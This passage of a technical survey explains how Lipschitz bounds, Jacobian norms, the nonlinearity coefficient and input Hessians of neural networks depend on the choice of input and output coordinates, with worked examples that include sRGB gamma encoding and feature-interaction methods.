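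The conversion factor can be large. Newhouse and colleagues compared two plain feedforward networks for CIFAR-10, each with about 45% accuracy. The network trained with constrained weights had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 in the RMS norm, and the other had a bound of 7,619. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, these become 0.87 and 435 in the $\ell_2$ norm. The constrained network therefore shrinks Euclidean perturbations, although its RMS bound alone might suggest that it amplifies them. The ratio of about 500 between the two networks' bounds is the same in both norms, and the constrained network was also more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks.

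To bound a transformer's Lipschitz constant, Newhouse and colleagues changed its design in three ways, two of them adapted from work by Large and colleagues. A standard residual connection adds a block's output to its input, which can double the Lipschitz constant at every layer even if the block's own constant is 1. They instead take a weighted average of the input and output, with a weight of $1/N$ on the output in a network of $N$ layers. They divide attention scores by the width $d$ rather than the usual $\sqrt d$, which limits the slope of attention as long as the activations stay small. They also remove layer normalization. After every training step they limit the weights' operator norms, and they compute the network's bound from the largest RMS norm at any token position.

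The bound depends on the scale of the token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text, because they are the input to this calculation. Multiplying all embeddings by ten and compensating in the next layers would divide the constant by ten. Newhouse and colleagues fix the scale by capping each embedding at an RMS norm of 1. Two embeddings can then differ by at most 2, so a constant of 10 limits the resulting difference in logits to 20.

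A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, predicted the next token with 60% accuracy and had a Lipschitz bound below 2. With 145 million parameters and text from the internet, a model with a bound of 10 reached only 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required allowing operator norms of up to 16 in each layer and training on four times as much text, and the bound rose to $10^{264}$. This bound is probably much larger than the true Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the worst cases of all the layers. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the resulting model and 148,480 in the baseline.

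## The Jacobian norm as a predictor of generalization

A Lipschitz constant describes a network at its most sensitive point. To predict how well a network will do on new data, researchers have instead averaged its sensitivity over many ordinary inputs. A common measure of sensitivity is the *Frobenius norm* of the Jacobian, $\|J\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In large experiments, image classifiers with a smaller average norm tended to generalize better. But two networks that classify every image identically can have very different norms, so it matters under what conditions networks are compared.

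### The correlation with test accuracy

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, chose the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian because it describes the response to random noise. If each input entry receives independent noise of variance $\epsilon$, the expected squared change in the outputs, here the class probabilities after the softmax, is about $\epsilon\|J\|_F^2$. They averaged the norm over test images, which requires no labels, and compared this average with the *generalization gap*, the accuracy on training images minus the accuracy on test images.

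Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The networks had 1 to 65,536 units per layer and 2 to 65 layers, and also differed in activation function, optimizer and other settings. They kept only the networks that fitted the training images perfectly or almost perfectly, 2,160 for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100. This restriction is important because a network that gives the same answer for every image has a norm of zero and almost no gap, but is useless. Among the remaining networks, those with smaller norms tended to have smaller gaps, and they found the same on their other two datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They call the relationship strong, but show it in scatter plots and give no correlation coefficient.

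They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one way. Both the gap and the norm tended to be smaller with correct labels than with random ones, with shifted and mirrored copies of the images than without, with ReLUs than with an activation function that levels off, and with small training batches than with the whole dataset at once.

Along ellipses in input space that passed through three MNIST training images, the Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each image and was lower between images of the same digit than between images of different digits. Along random ellipses, which pass far from the data, it stayed roughly constant. A network's average norm therefore depends on which inputs are included in the average.

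### Multiplying the logits by a constant

Multiplying all logits by a positive constant $c$ changes no predicted class. Before the softmax, it multiplies the norm by $c$, just as it does the Lipschitz constant. After the softmax, the norm can go either way. With two classes, let $z$ be the difference between the logits and $p$ the probability of the first class. The two probabilities have the gradients $p(1-p)\nabla z$ and $-p(1-p)\nabla z$, so

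$$\|J_{\text{after}}\|_F = \sqrt2\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla z\|_2.$$

Scaling the logits by $c$ multiplies $\nabla z$ by $c$. On the decision boundary, $p$ stays at ½, so the norm grows in proportion to $c$. Everywhere else, increasing $c$ also pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1, which shrinks $p(1-p)$, and the norm falls towards zero once $c$ is large enough. The table shows this at $x = 1$ for a network with one input $x$ and logits $cx$ and $-cx$.

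| $c$ | Probability of the first class | Norm before softmax | Norm after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.41 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.83 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 7.07 | 0.0006 |

All four networks have the same accuracy on any dataset, and therefore the same generalization gap. But increasing $c$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the Jacobian norm before the softmax by five and divides the norm after it by more than 400.

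The formula also explains why the norm doesn't reliably show whether a single image is classified correctly. Novak and colleagues found that the images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but that some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny for any confident prediction, right or wrong, so a misclassified image can have a low norm. They derive similar expressions for many classes, assuming that the gradients of the logits have about the same size everywhere. To the extent that this holds, the norm after the softmax mainly reflects the network's confidence. They still report that it predicted test performance better than the norm before the softmax.

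### Convolutional networks

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, reached the opposite conclusion about the softmax. They studied mostly convolutional networks and compared sensitivity with the cross-entropy loss on test images instead of the accuracy gap. Across four standard architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test loss had a correlation of 0.41 with the Jacobian norm taken before the softmax and 0.12 with the norm taken after it.

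Their own measure, $S$, reached 0.65. To compute it, they add random noise to the images and take the variance of the resulting change in the average logit. This needs no derivatives and took less than a tenth of the time. In another experiment, with networks trained on a small part of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the logarithms of $S$ and the loss was 0.97.

The scale of the logits could explain much of this correlation. Multiplying the logits by $c$ multiplies $S$ by $c^2$, and multiplies the loss by roughly $c$ if confident mistakes dominate the loss. The loss is then proportional to $\sqrt S$, as Forouzesh and colleagues also derive by a rough approximation. Two networks that make the same mistakes would fit this relationship if one had larger logits. The scale varied widely in some of their experiments because they drew the initial weights from a standard normal distribution regardless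 of layer width. According to their formula for untrained networks, widening four hidden layers from 100 to 500 units multiplies $S$ by 625.

They tested the effect of scale on MNIST with *temperature scaling*, which divides a trained network's logits by a constant so that its probabilities better match how often it is right. The correlation between $S$ and the loss fell only from 0.96 to 0.84, but the correlation between $S$ and the share of misclassified images went from −0.76 to 0.09. In this test, low sensitivity was associated with a low loss but not with fewer mistakes.

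$S$ has a further problem, because the average logit has no influence on the predictions. Subtracting it from each logit would change no probability but would make $S$ exactly zero. $S$ works only if the average logit happens to vary about as much as the differences between logits.

### Standardizing the colour channels

Many people standardize images channel by channel. If the first layer compensates, the columns of the Jacobian that belong to channel $k$ are $s_k$ times their old size, where $s_k$ is the channel's standard deviation. Writing $J_k$ for this group of columns, we get

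$$\|\tilde J\|_F^2 = \sum_k s_k^2\,\|J_k\|_F^2.$$

If all channels have the same standard deviation, standardizing the images changes every network's Jacobian norm by the same factor, so the networks' ranking stays the same. Otherwise the ranking can change. Suppose the images have a red channel with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a blue one with 0.20. On the raw images, network A has a Jacobian norm of 4 for red and 1 for blue, and network B has 3 for both. A has the smaller total norm on the raw images (4.12 against 4.24), but B has the smaller one on the standardized images (0.96 against 1.02).

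Novak and colleagues normalized all inputs the same way, so within each dataset they compared all networks in the same input coordinates. Forouzesh and colleagues point out that a common input distribution rules out differences in input scale. Norms from two papers can be safely compared only if both used the same dataset, preprocessing and output stage. Even then, the scale of the logits can differ, because training determines it separately for each network. The ranking of two networks may also change with the choice of coordinates, as with networks A and B.

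### The nonlinearity coefficient

In *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, Philipp and Carbonell (2018) argue that such norms, including the one used by Novak and colleagues, are unreliable predictors. In their main example, a network's first linear layer feeds into batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's activations over a batch. Multiplying all images by $c$ makes the Jacobian $c$ times smaller, but the course of training and the final test error stay the same because the normalization removes the factor. Similarly, multiplying the loss by a constant and adjusting the learning rate to compensate rescales the gradients of the loss without changing training.

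They also object that some measures depend on the number of inputs. At initialization, the typical entry of the gradient shrinks as the number of inputs grows, while the gradient's Euclidean length stays about the same (see the previous section). The objection therefore applies to measures based on the size of single entries, but not to the Frobenius norm. The same is true of dependence on the width of hidden layers.

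A norm can also miss nonlinearity altogether. Take a zigzag function with slopes of 1 and −1. Its derivative has the same absolute value however short the period, although with a short period the output changes erratically from one input to the next. Philipp and Carbonell therefore divide the sensitivity by how much the outputs vary over the data. Their *nonlinearity coefficient* (NLC) is

$$\mathrm{NLC}(f,\mathcal D) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(J(x)\,\mathrm{Cov}_x\,J(x)^\top\big)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathrm{Cov}_f)}},$$

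where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of the inputs, and $\mathrm{Cov}_x$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_f$ are the covariance matrices of inputs and outputs. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The numerator is the mean squared output change that the Jacobian predicts when the input moves by a random amount typical of the data. The denominator is the mean squared distance of the outputs from their average. For the zigzag, with inputs that have a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient is about 69 if the period is 0.1 and about 690 if it is 0.01.

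For a linear map $f(x) = Wx + b$ that is not constant on the data, the Jacobian is $W$ everywhere and the outputs have covariance $W\,\mathrm{Cov}_x W^\top$, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the coefficient is 1. For example, if the lengths and masses of planks are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.5 metres and 4 kilograms, the numerator for the price is $3^2\cdot0.5^2 + 0.2^2\cdot4^2 = 2.89$, which is also the variance of the price.

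Now change the inputs to $u = Ax + a$ with an invertible matrix $A$. The Jacobian becomes $JA^{-1}$ and the covariance becomes $A\,\mathrm{Cov}_x A^\top$, so

$$(JA^{-1})(A\,\mathrm{Cov}_x A^\top)(JA^{-1})^\top = J\,\mathrm{Cov}_x J^\top.$$

Neither the outputs nor the coefficient has changed, so the coefficient is the same for raw images, standardized images, and any invertible linear mixture of the pixels. Scaling each input by its own standard deviation would not guarantee this, because it ignores correlations between inputs.

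The coefficient does this by using the inverse covariance of the data as a metric, $G = \mathrm{Cov}_x^{-1}$. Under this metric, one standard deviation along any principal component of the data has length one. The numerator equals the mean squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian with respect to the whitened inputs.

The coefficient keeps its value when the outputs are shifted, rotated or uniformly rescaled. Replacing $f$ by $Bf$ turns both traces into $\mathrm{Tr}(B M B^\top) = \mathrm{Tr}(B^\top B M)$, where $M$ is the matrix in each trace. If $B$ is a rotation times a constant $k$, then $B^\top B = k^2 I$ and the factor $k^2$ cancels. With any other $B$, the value generally changes, because the squared coefficient is an average of each output's squared coefficient, weighted by that output's variance. For example, if two outputs have equal variances and coefficients of 1 and 3, the joint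 coefficient is 2.24. If we express the second output in a unit ten times smaller, it rises to 2.99.

The table compares the measures under changes that leave every predicted class the same, assuming the network compensates for any change to the inputs. All constants are positive.

| Change | Norm before softmax | Norm after softmax | NLC of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs multiplied by $c$ | divided by $c$ | divided by $c$ | same |
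| Colour channels rescaled separately | changes | changes | same |
| Inputs mixed by an invertible matrix | changes | changes | same |
| Inputs re-encoded nonlinearly | changes | changes | changes |
| All logits multiplied by $c$ | multiplied by $c$ | changes | same |
| Same function of the input added to every logit | changes | same | changes |

### Predicting test error before training

Philipp and Carbonell computed the coefficient for untrained networks and tested whether it predicted the test error after training. They generated 750 fully connected architectures at random, 250 for each of three datasets, and trained each with 40 learning rates. Only architectures with an initial coefficient between about 1 and 3 reached the best test errors. The coefficient measured after training correlated less strongly with test error than the coefficient measured before training.

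A value in this range was necessary for a good result, but some architectures within it still did badly, often because their outputs were almost the same for every input. Architectures with very high coefficients sometimes still fit the training data perfectly, so a high value hindered generalization more than training.

Many ordinary design choices affect the coefficient. In a batch-normalized network, each ReLU layer multiplies it by about 1.21, and a network with 48 such layers had a coefficient of about 7,400. The corresponding tanh network had a coefficient of 60.

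Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient: A Practical Guide to Neural Architecture Design*, added 552 convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and recommended a wider range, from 1 to 5. He could not narrow it because different types of architecture did best at different values. He chose the learning rate for the convolutional networks using test error, so their test errors are somewhat optimistic.

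These experiments don't show that the coefficient predicts better than the Jacobian norm. Novak and colleagues measured trained networks, which makes prediction easier. Philipp and Carbonell acknowledge that most of the measures they criticize would also have had significant predictive value in their own study. They favor the coefficient mainly because it is invariant and can be interpreted as a measure of nonlinearity.

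### Dependence on the data

The Jacobian norm at one image depends only on the network and the coordinates. The coefficient also depends on the distribution of inputs, as Philipp acknowledges. A single ReLU has a coefficient of 1.21 if its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, but 1 if they are all positive, since it is linear there. Averaging the Jacobian norm over test images makes it depend on the data too, but the coefficient also uses the data to measure input displacements and normalize the outputs.

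If the inputs have a Gaussian distribution, the coefficient is never below 1, and it equals 1 only for linear functions. With real data, it can fall below 1. For example, if the inputs form two separate clusters and the network returns 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other, its Jacobian is zero at every data point, so the coefficient is 0 even though the function is far from linear. Philipp found that for untrained networks on his datasets, Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance gave almost the same value as the real data, so this problem mostly affects trained networks.

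The covariance metric also gives no weight to directions in which the data do not vary. If a border pixel is black in every image, its column of the Jacobian has no effect on the coefficient, however large its entries are. This makes sense for predicting accuracy on similar images, but not for measuring robustness to an attacker, who could still change that pixel.

A nonlinear re-encoding of the inputs can change the coefficient even if the input distribution is transformed to match. Suppose a network receives the logarithm of a person's income and returns it unchanged. Its coefficient is 1. If a second network receives the income in dollars and computes the logarithm, and the logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its coefficient is $\sqrt{e^3(e-1)} \approx 5.9$. The two networks give the same output for every person, but only one of their coefficients is within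 Philipp's recommended range.

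## The input Hessian under nonlinear coordinate changes

Researchers use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to measure how sharply an output curves and to find pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other. A nonlinear change of coordinates adds a term containing the gradient to the Hessian's transformation rule. This term matters in practice because ordinary image files encode light nonlinearly.

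### Pixel values and luminance

The number stored for a pixel is not proportional to the light that a screen emits. Most images follow the sRGB standard, which applies a curve to each colour channel. The International Color Consortium's *sRGB* registry entry gives the curve as

$$C' = \begin{cases}12.92\,C & \text{if } C \le 0.0031308,\\ 1.055\,C^{1/2.4} - 0.055 & \text{if } C > 0.0031308,\end{cases}$$

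where $C$ is the channel's light intensity and $C'$ the stored value, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Despite the exponent of 1/2.4, the whole curve is close to a plain power of 1/2.2, as Stokes, Anderson and colleagues (1996), in *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*, explain in their original proposal for sRGB. For a grey pixel with luminance $Y$ (its light output relative to white) and pixel value $v$, we can therefore use

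$$v = Y^{1/2.2}, \qquad Y = v^{2.2}.$$

This is *gamma encoding*. A pixel value of 0.5 produces only about 22% of the luminance of white.

The exponent comes from cathode-ray monitors, whose light output rose roughly as the 2.2 power of the signal. The encoding also suits human vision because it reserves more of the 256 levels for dark tones. Stokes and colleagues calculate that a middle grey gets a level of about 117 with gamma encoding but would get 46 if files stored luminance directly, which would leave too few dark levels and cause visible bands. They recommend luminance for simulating light, for example when blending transparent objects, and pixel values for compression and other operations that depend on how an image looks.

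We can differentiate the same classifier with respect to either quantity. Suppose that its output is simply the luminance of one pixel. With respect to $Y$, the first derivative is 1 and the second is 0. With respect to $v$,

$$\frac{d^2}{dv^2}\,v^{2.2} = 2.2\cdot1.2\,v^{0.2} = 2.64\,v^{0.2},$$

which is about 2.30 at $v = 0.5$. The output is a straight line in one coordinate and a curve in the other because equal steps in pixel value are unequal steps in luminance. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.084 to the luminance, and going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.107.

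Second derivatives also depend on differences in the encoding that are too small to see. The exact sRGB curve and the 2.2 power differ by less than 1% of the luminance of white at every pixel value. At $v = 0.5$ their second derivatives are similar, 2.33 and 2.30. But the sRGB curve is a straight line for the eleven darkest levels, so at $v = 0.02$ its second derivative is 0, while the 2.2 power has a second derivative of 1.2.

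### The second-order rule

Let $x = \psi(u)$ express the old coordinates in terms of the new ones, and let $J_\psi$ be the matrix of derivatives $\partial x_k/\partial u_i$. This is the inverse of the matrix $A$ from the first section. The re-encoded network is $\tilde f(u) = f(\psi(u))$, and the chain rule gives its first derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial u_i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{\partial\psi_k}{\partial u_i}.$$

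Each summand is a product of two factors that both depend on $u$. Differentiating the left-hand factor by the chain rule brings in the second derivatives of $f$, and differentiating the right-hand factor brings in those of $\psi$:

$$\frac{\partial^2\tilde f}{\partial u_i\,\partial u_j} = \sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_k\,\partial x_l}\,\frac{\partial\psi_k}{\partial u_i}\,\frac{\partial\psi_l}{\partial u_j} + \sum_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\,\frac{\partial^2\psi_k}{\partial u_i\,\partial u_j}.$$

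In matrix form, with $H$ for the Hessian of $f$ and $\nabla^2\psi_k$ for the Hessian of the $k$-th old coordinate as a function of the new ones, this is

$$\tilde H = J_\psi^\top H\,J_\psi + \sum_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\,\nabla^2\psi_k.$$

The product $J_\psi^\top H J_\psi$ expresses the curvature that $f$ had in the old coordinates in terms of the new ones. The sum, or *gradient term*, comes from the curvature of the re-encoding. For example, if a cyclist accelerates on a hill of constant slope, her height is a curved function of time even though the hill is straight. The curve is more pronounced on a steeper hill, and on level ground her acceleration has no effect on her height.

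The gradient term vanishes wherever the gradient is zero. It also vanishes everywhere if the change of coordinates $\psi$ is affine, meaning linear apart from a shift, because its second derivatives are then zero. Standardizing the pixels, rotating the axes and changing units are all affine.

Campolo and Cardin (2023), in *A Basic Mechanical and Geometric Framework for Quasi-Static Manipulation*, state the same rule for robots, where the Hessian of the energy measures stiffness. In one of their examples, a robot steadies a pendulum through a spring. At equilibrium, the derivative of the energy is zero with respect to the pendulum's angle, but generally not with respect to the position of the robot's end of the spring. Replacing the angle with a nonlinear function of itself therefore adds no gradient term to the Hessian, but doing the same to the robot's position generally does.

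### Creating, removing and reversing curvature

The table applies the rule to four outputs that depend on one grey pixel, all evaluated at $v = 0.5$.

| Output | Second derivative in luminance | Second derivative in pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| $Y$ | 0 | 2.30 |
| $Y^{1/2.2}$, which equals $v$ | −2.62 | 0 |
| $\sqrt Y$, which equals $v^{1.1}$ | −2.46 | 0.21 |
| $(v - 0.5)^2$ | 2.18 | 2 |

Changing the coordinate from luminance to pixel value creates curvature in the first row, removes it in the second and reverses its sign in the third. The gradient of the output in the last row is zero at this point, so only the size of its second derivative changes.

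With a free choice of coordinates, we can give a smooth network any Hessian we like at a point where its gradient is not zero. Measure all inputs from that point and suppose that $\partial f/\partial x_1 \neq 0$. Let

$$x_1 = u_1 + \tfrac12\,u^\top Q\,u$$

for some symmetric matrix $Q$, and leave the other coordinates as they are. At the point itself $J_\psi$ is the identity, so the gradient doesn't change, but the Hessian becomes $H + (\partial f/\partial x_1)\,Q$. To obtain a desired Hessian $T$, set $Q = (T - H)/(\partial f/\partial x_1)$. This resembles the cat that Kindermans and colleagues put into saliency maps, except that here the gradient stays the same as well as the prediction.

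A coordinate change can even remove the curvature throughout a region. The function $f = x_1x_2$ is curved near the point $(1, 1)$, but in the coordinates $u_1 = x_1x_2$ and $u_2 = x_2$ it becomes $f = u_1$, whose Hessian is zero. This coordinate change is valid wherever $x_2 \neq 0$.

### ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the Hessian of each of its logits is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it does not exist. Suppose such a network receives luminances. Within one linear piece, $f = \sum_i w_iY_i + b$, and in pixel values the Hessian is diagonal with the entries

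$$2.64\,w_i\,v_i^{0.2}.$$

All of this curvature comes from the encoding. For two pixels with $v = 0.5$ and weights of 3 and −2, the entries are 6.9 and −4.6, so the output looks like a saddle in pixel values even though the network is linear in luminances there. Conversely, a ReLU network that receives pixel values has zero Hessian in pixel values but not in luminances.

Of course, ReLU networks do compute nonlinear functions, but all their nonlinearity is at the kinks. To study it through second derivatives, researchers first smooth the network. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces each ReLU after training by SoftPlus, the function

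$$s_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Its second derivative at $z = 0$ is $\beta/4$, so the measured curvature at a kink depends on $\beta$. It also depends on the coordinates of the hidden layer. If we multiply a unit's activation by ten and compensate in its outgoing weight before the replacement, the unit contributes $s_\beta(10z)/10$, which equals $s_{10\beta}(z)$, and its curvature at the kink is ten times larger.

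Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, avoid this problem by smoothing the network's output instead of its units. They average $f$ over inputs $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, and take the Hessian of this average. Averaging the Hessians of the ReLU network itself would give zero. Instead they extend a result known as Stein's lemma and show that the smoothed Hessian equals

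$$\mathbb E_\delta\big[\Sigma^{-1}\,\delta\,\nabla f(x + \delta)^\top\big].$$

The estimation method draws many perturbations, computes the gradient at each perturbed input, multiplies that gradient by the perturbation as in the formula, and averages the results. It measures how the gradient varies with the direction and size of the step, and requires only gradients of the original network.

In one test, Torop and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a function of two inputs whose mixed second derivative had a different value in each quadrant (5, 3, 12 and −10). With equal, independent noise in both inputs, their estimate at the origin stayed near 2.5, the average of the four values, for all but the smallest amounts of noise. The SoftPlus version reached 2.5 only within a narrow range of $\beta$.

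The average gives each quadrant equal weight because the noise is equally likely to fall in each. Correlated noise would fall more often in some quadrants than in others, so the choice of $\Sigma$ affects the result. The overall size of $\Sigma$ also matters. For a single ReLU at its kink, the smoothed second derivative is $0.40/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, so doubling $\sigma$ halves the derivative.

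If we change the coordinates linearly and convert $\Sigma$ to match, the smoothed Hessian follows the rule $J_\psi^\top H J_\psi$. But using $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$ in both coordinate systems generally smooths the network differently in each. Under gamma encoding, no choice of $\Sigma$ makes the two smoothed networks match exactly, because noise that is Gaussian in pixel value is not Gaussian in luminance.

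### Interactions between features

The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are the mixed derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. Each measures how much the effect of one input changes when another input changes, and Torop and colleagues define the interaction between two features as this derivative. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find groups of pixels that jointly influence an image classifier's score for a class. The method starts from a pixel with a high attribution, adds pixels whose mixed derivative with it exceeds a threshold $\mu$, and continues from the one with the strongest interaction until the group is full. A segmentation of the image keeps the groups spatially coherent.

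The simplest function with an interaction is $f = x_1x_2$. Its mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2},\quad u_2 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad x_1x_2 = \frac{u_1^2 - u_2^2}{2}.$$

The Hessian changes accordingly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the new coordinates, the output is a function of $u_1$ plus a function of $u_2$, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ do not interact. Mehrotra and colleagues define interaction more generally, saying that features interact if $f$ cannot be written as a sum of functions that each omit one of them. By that definition too, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact but $u_1$ and $u_2$ do not.

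The gradient term is zero for a rotation because rotations are linear. At any input to a smooth network, the Hessian is symmetric, so some rotation of the axes makes it diagonal and removes all pairwise interactions at that input. This rotation usually differs between inputs.

Whether a function has interactions therefore depends on which features we use to describe its input. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are neighbouring pixels, the effect of one may depend on the other even though their average brightness and their difference have independent effects. A claim about the two pixels is still meaningful because the camera defines them. But large mixed derivatives do not show that no choice of features would make the effects independent, and we cannot count a network's interactions without saying which features we mean. The problem is more serious for hidden activations if nothing singles out a particular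 set of axes.

Re-encoding each input separately does less damage. Each old coordinate $x_k$ then depends only on $u_k$, so the gradient term affects only the diagonal, and for $i \neq j$

$$\frac{\partial^2\tilde f}{\partial u_i\,\partial u_j} = \psi_i'(u_i)\,\psi_j'(u_j)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

Gamma encoding therefore neither creates nor removes interactions between grey pixels, but it can change their ranking. Suppose two pairs of pixels, one with values of 0.9 and the other with values of 0.1, have the same mixed derivative in luminance. In pixel values, the bright pair's mixed derivative is about 195 times the dark pair's, so a fixed threshold could select only the bright pair. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255 can also change what the threshold selects, because it makes every mixed derivative 65,025 times smaller.

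The condition in *H-Sets* also uses the mixed derivative without taking its absolute value, so $f = -x_1x_2$ would not count as an interaction for a positive $\mu$. Replacing $x_1$ by $1 - x_1$, as in a photographic negative, reverses the sign of the mixed derivative and makes it count. Some other methods square the mixed derivative, which removes the dependence on sign but no longer distinguishes inputs that reinforce each other's effects from inputs that weaken them.

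Interactions depend on how we write the output, too. Suppose a classifier with two classes computes $z = w^\top x + b$, the difference between its logits, and converts it to a probability $p$. There are no interactions in $z$. In $p$, the mixed derivative is

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = p(1-p)(1-2p)\,w_iw_j,$$

which is zero at $p = \tfrac12$ but otherwise makes every pair of inputs with nonzero weights interact. A paper that reports interactions should therefore state whether it measured them in logits or in probabilities.

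### The covariant Hessian

It is possible to subtract the gradient term in a systematic way. The *covariant Hessian*, as Kristiadi and colleagues define it for weights, is the ordinary Hessian minus a correction that contains the gradient:

$$H^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} - \sum_k\Gamma^k_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}.$$

The numbers $\Gamma^k_{ij}$ describe a *connection*, a rule that determines which paths through the input space count as straight and travelled at constant speed. If every $\Gamma^k_{ij}$ is zero, the straight paths are straight lines in the current coordinates, and the covariant Hessian equals the ordinary one.

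Suppose we choose a connection with $\Gamma = 0$ in the coordinates $x$. To describe the same connection in the coordinates $u$, we need

$$\tilde\Gamma^k_{ij} = \sum_o\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial x_o}\,\frac{\partial^2\psi_o}{\partial u_i\,\partial u_j}.$$

Multiplying by $\partial\tilde f/\partial u_k$ and summing over $k$ gives the gradient term. The correction cancels this term, leaving $J_\psi^\top H J_\psi$, which is the transformation rule for a metric. With a general connection, $\tilde\Gamma$ has a further term, but the same rule holds.

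For the grey pixel there is one coordinate and therefore one number $\Gamma$. Let it be zero in luminance. In pixel value it is then

$$\tilde\Gamma = \frac{\psi''(v)}{\psi'(v)} = \frac{2.64\,v^{0.2}}{2.2\,v^{1.2}} = \frac{1.2}{v}.$$

At $v = 0.5$ this is 2.4. An output equal to the luminance has a first derivative of 0.958 and a second derivative of 2.30 with respect to $v$. Its covariant second derivative is therefore $2.30 - 2.4\cdot0.958 = 0$, which matches its second derivative with respect to luminance.

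But the zero depends on the choice of connection. If we instead set $\Gamma = 0$ in pixel value and convert that connection to luminance, it becomes $-0.545/Y$, or −2.51 at this point. The covariant second derivative of the same output is then 2.30 in pixel value and 2.51 in luminance. These two numbers agree under the transformation rule, just as the two zeros do, so we can't use consistency to choose between connections, just as we can't use it to choose between metrics.

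The choice of connection determines which fades from dark to light count as evenly paced. If $\Gamma = 0$ in luminance, an evenly paced fade adds equal amounts of light in equal times. If $\Gamma = 0$ in pixel value, it changes the stored number by equal steps, which look roughly equal to a viewer. The covariant Hessian, applied twice to the same direction, gives the second derivative of the output along the evenly paced fade in that direction. An engineer who studies changes in exposure might prefer the luminance connection, and someone who studies visible changes might prefer the pixel one.

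In the geometry that Kristiadi and colleagues use, the metric determines the connection. In one dimension, $\Gamma = G'/(2G)$, where $G$ is the squared length of a unit step and $G'$ is its derivative. If we measure length by luminance, $G = \psi'(v)^2$ in the pixel-value coordinate $v$, so $\Gamma$ is again $1.2/v$. Automatic differentiation computes the ordinary Hessian, which amounts to setting $\Gamma = 0$ in whatever coordinates the programmer used.

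### What survives without a connection

Where the gradient is zero, the correction is zero for every connection, and the Hessian transforms as $\tilde H = J_\psi^\top H J_\psi$ under every smooth change of coordinates with an invertible $J_\psi$. Its eigenvalues can still change, but Campolo and Cardin show that they stay the same if $J_\psi$ is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). For example, the function $x_1x_2$ has zero gradient at the origin, and its Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1. If we measure $x_1$ in a unit a hundred times smaller, they become 0.01 and −0.01.

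The numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues do not change, a result known as Sylvester's law of inertia. For any displacement $\delta u$,

$$\delta u^\top\tilde H\,\delta u = (J_\psi\,\delta u)^\top H\,(J_\psi\,\delta u),$$

so the output curves upwards along $\delta u$ in the new coordinates exactly when it does so along the corresponding displacement in the old ones. The number of positive eigenvalues is the largest dimension of a subspace in which every nonzero displacement gives upward curvature. An invertible matrix maps such a subspace to another of the same dimension, so this number is the same in both coordinate systems. The same argument with downward curvature covers the negative eigenvalues, and the remaining eigenvalues are zero.

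At the origin, $x_1x_2$ therefore has a saddle in all coordinates, whether or not those coordinates interact. We need a metric $G$ to measure how strongly it curves. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of $G^{-1}H$ are invariant if $G$ transforms as a metric, but they still depend on which $G$ we chose originally.

The table shows which properties of the ordinary Hessian each kind of change preserves at corresponding inputs.

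| Change of coordinates | Where the gradient is zero | Where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | eigenvalues | eigenvalues |
| Any invertible affine change | numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues | the same numbers |
| Each input re-encoded separately | the same numbers, and which pairs interact | which pairs interact |
| Any smooth change with an invertible Jacobian | the same numbers | none of these |

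The middle column is more useful for training losses than for inputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is zero at a minimum, but training does not force the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels to be zero at a particular photograph. A ReLU network can have a zero gradient throughout one of its linear pieces, but the Hessian is also zero there, so the eigenvalue counts only confirm that the output is flat.

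## Measured curvature of image classifiers

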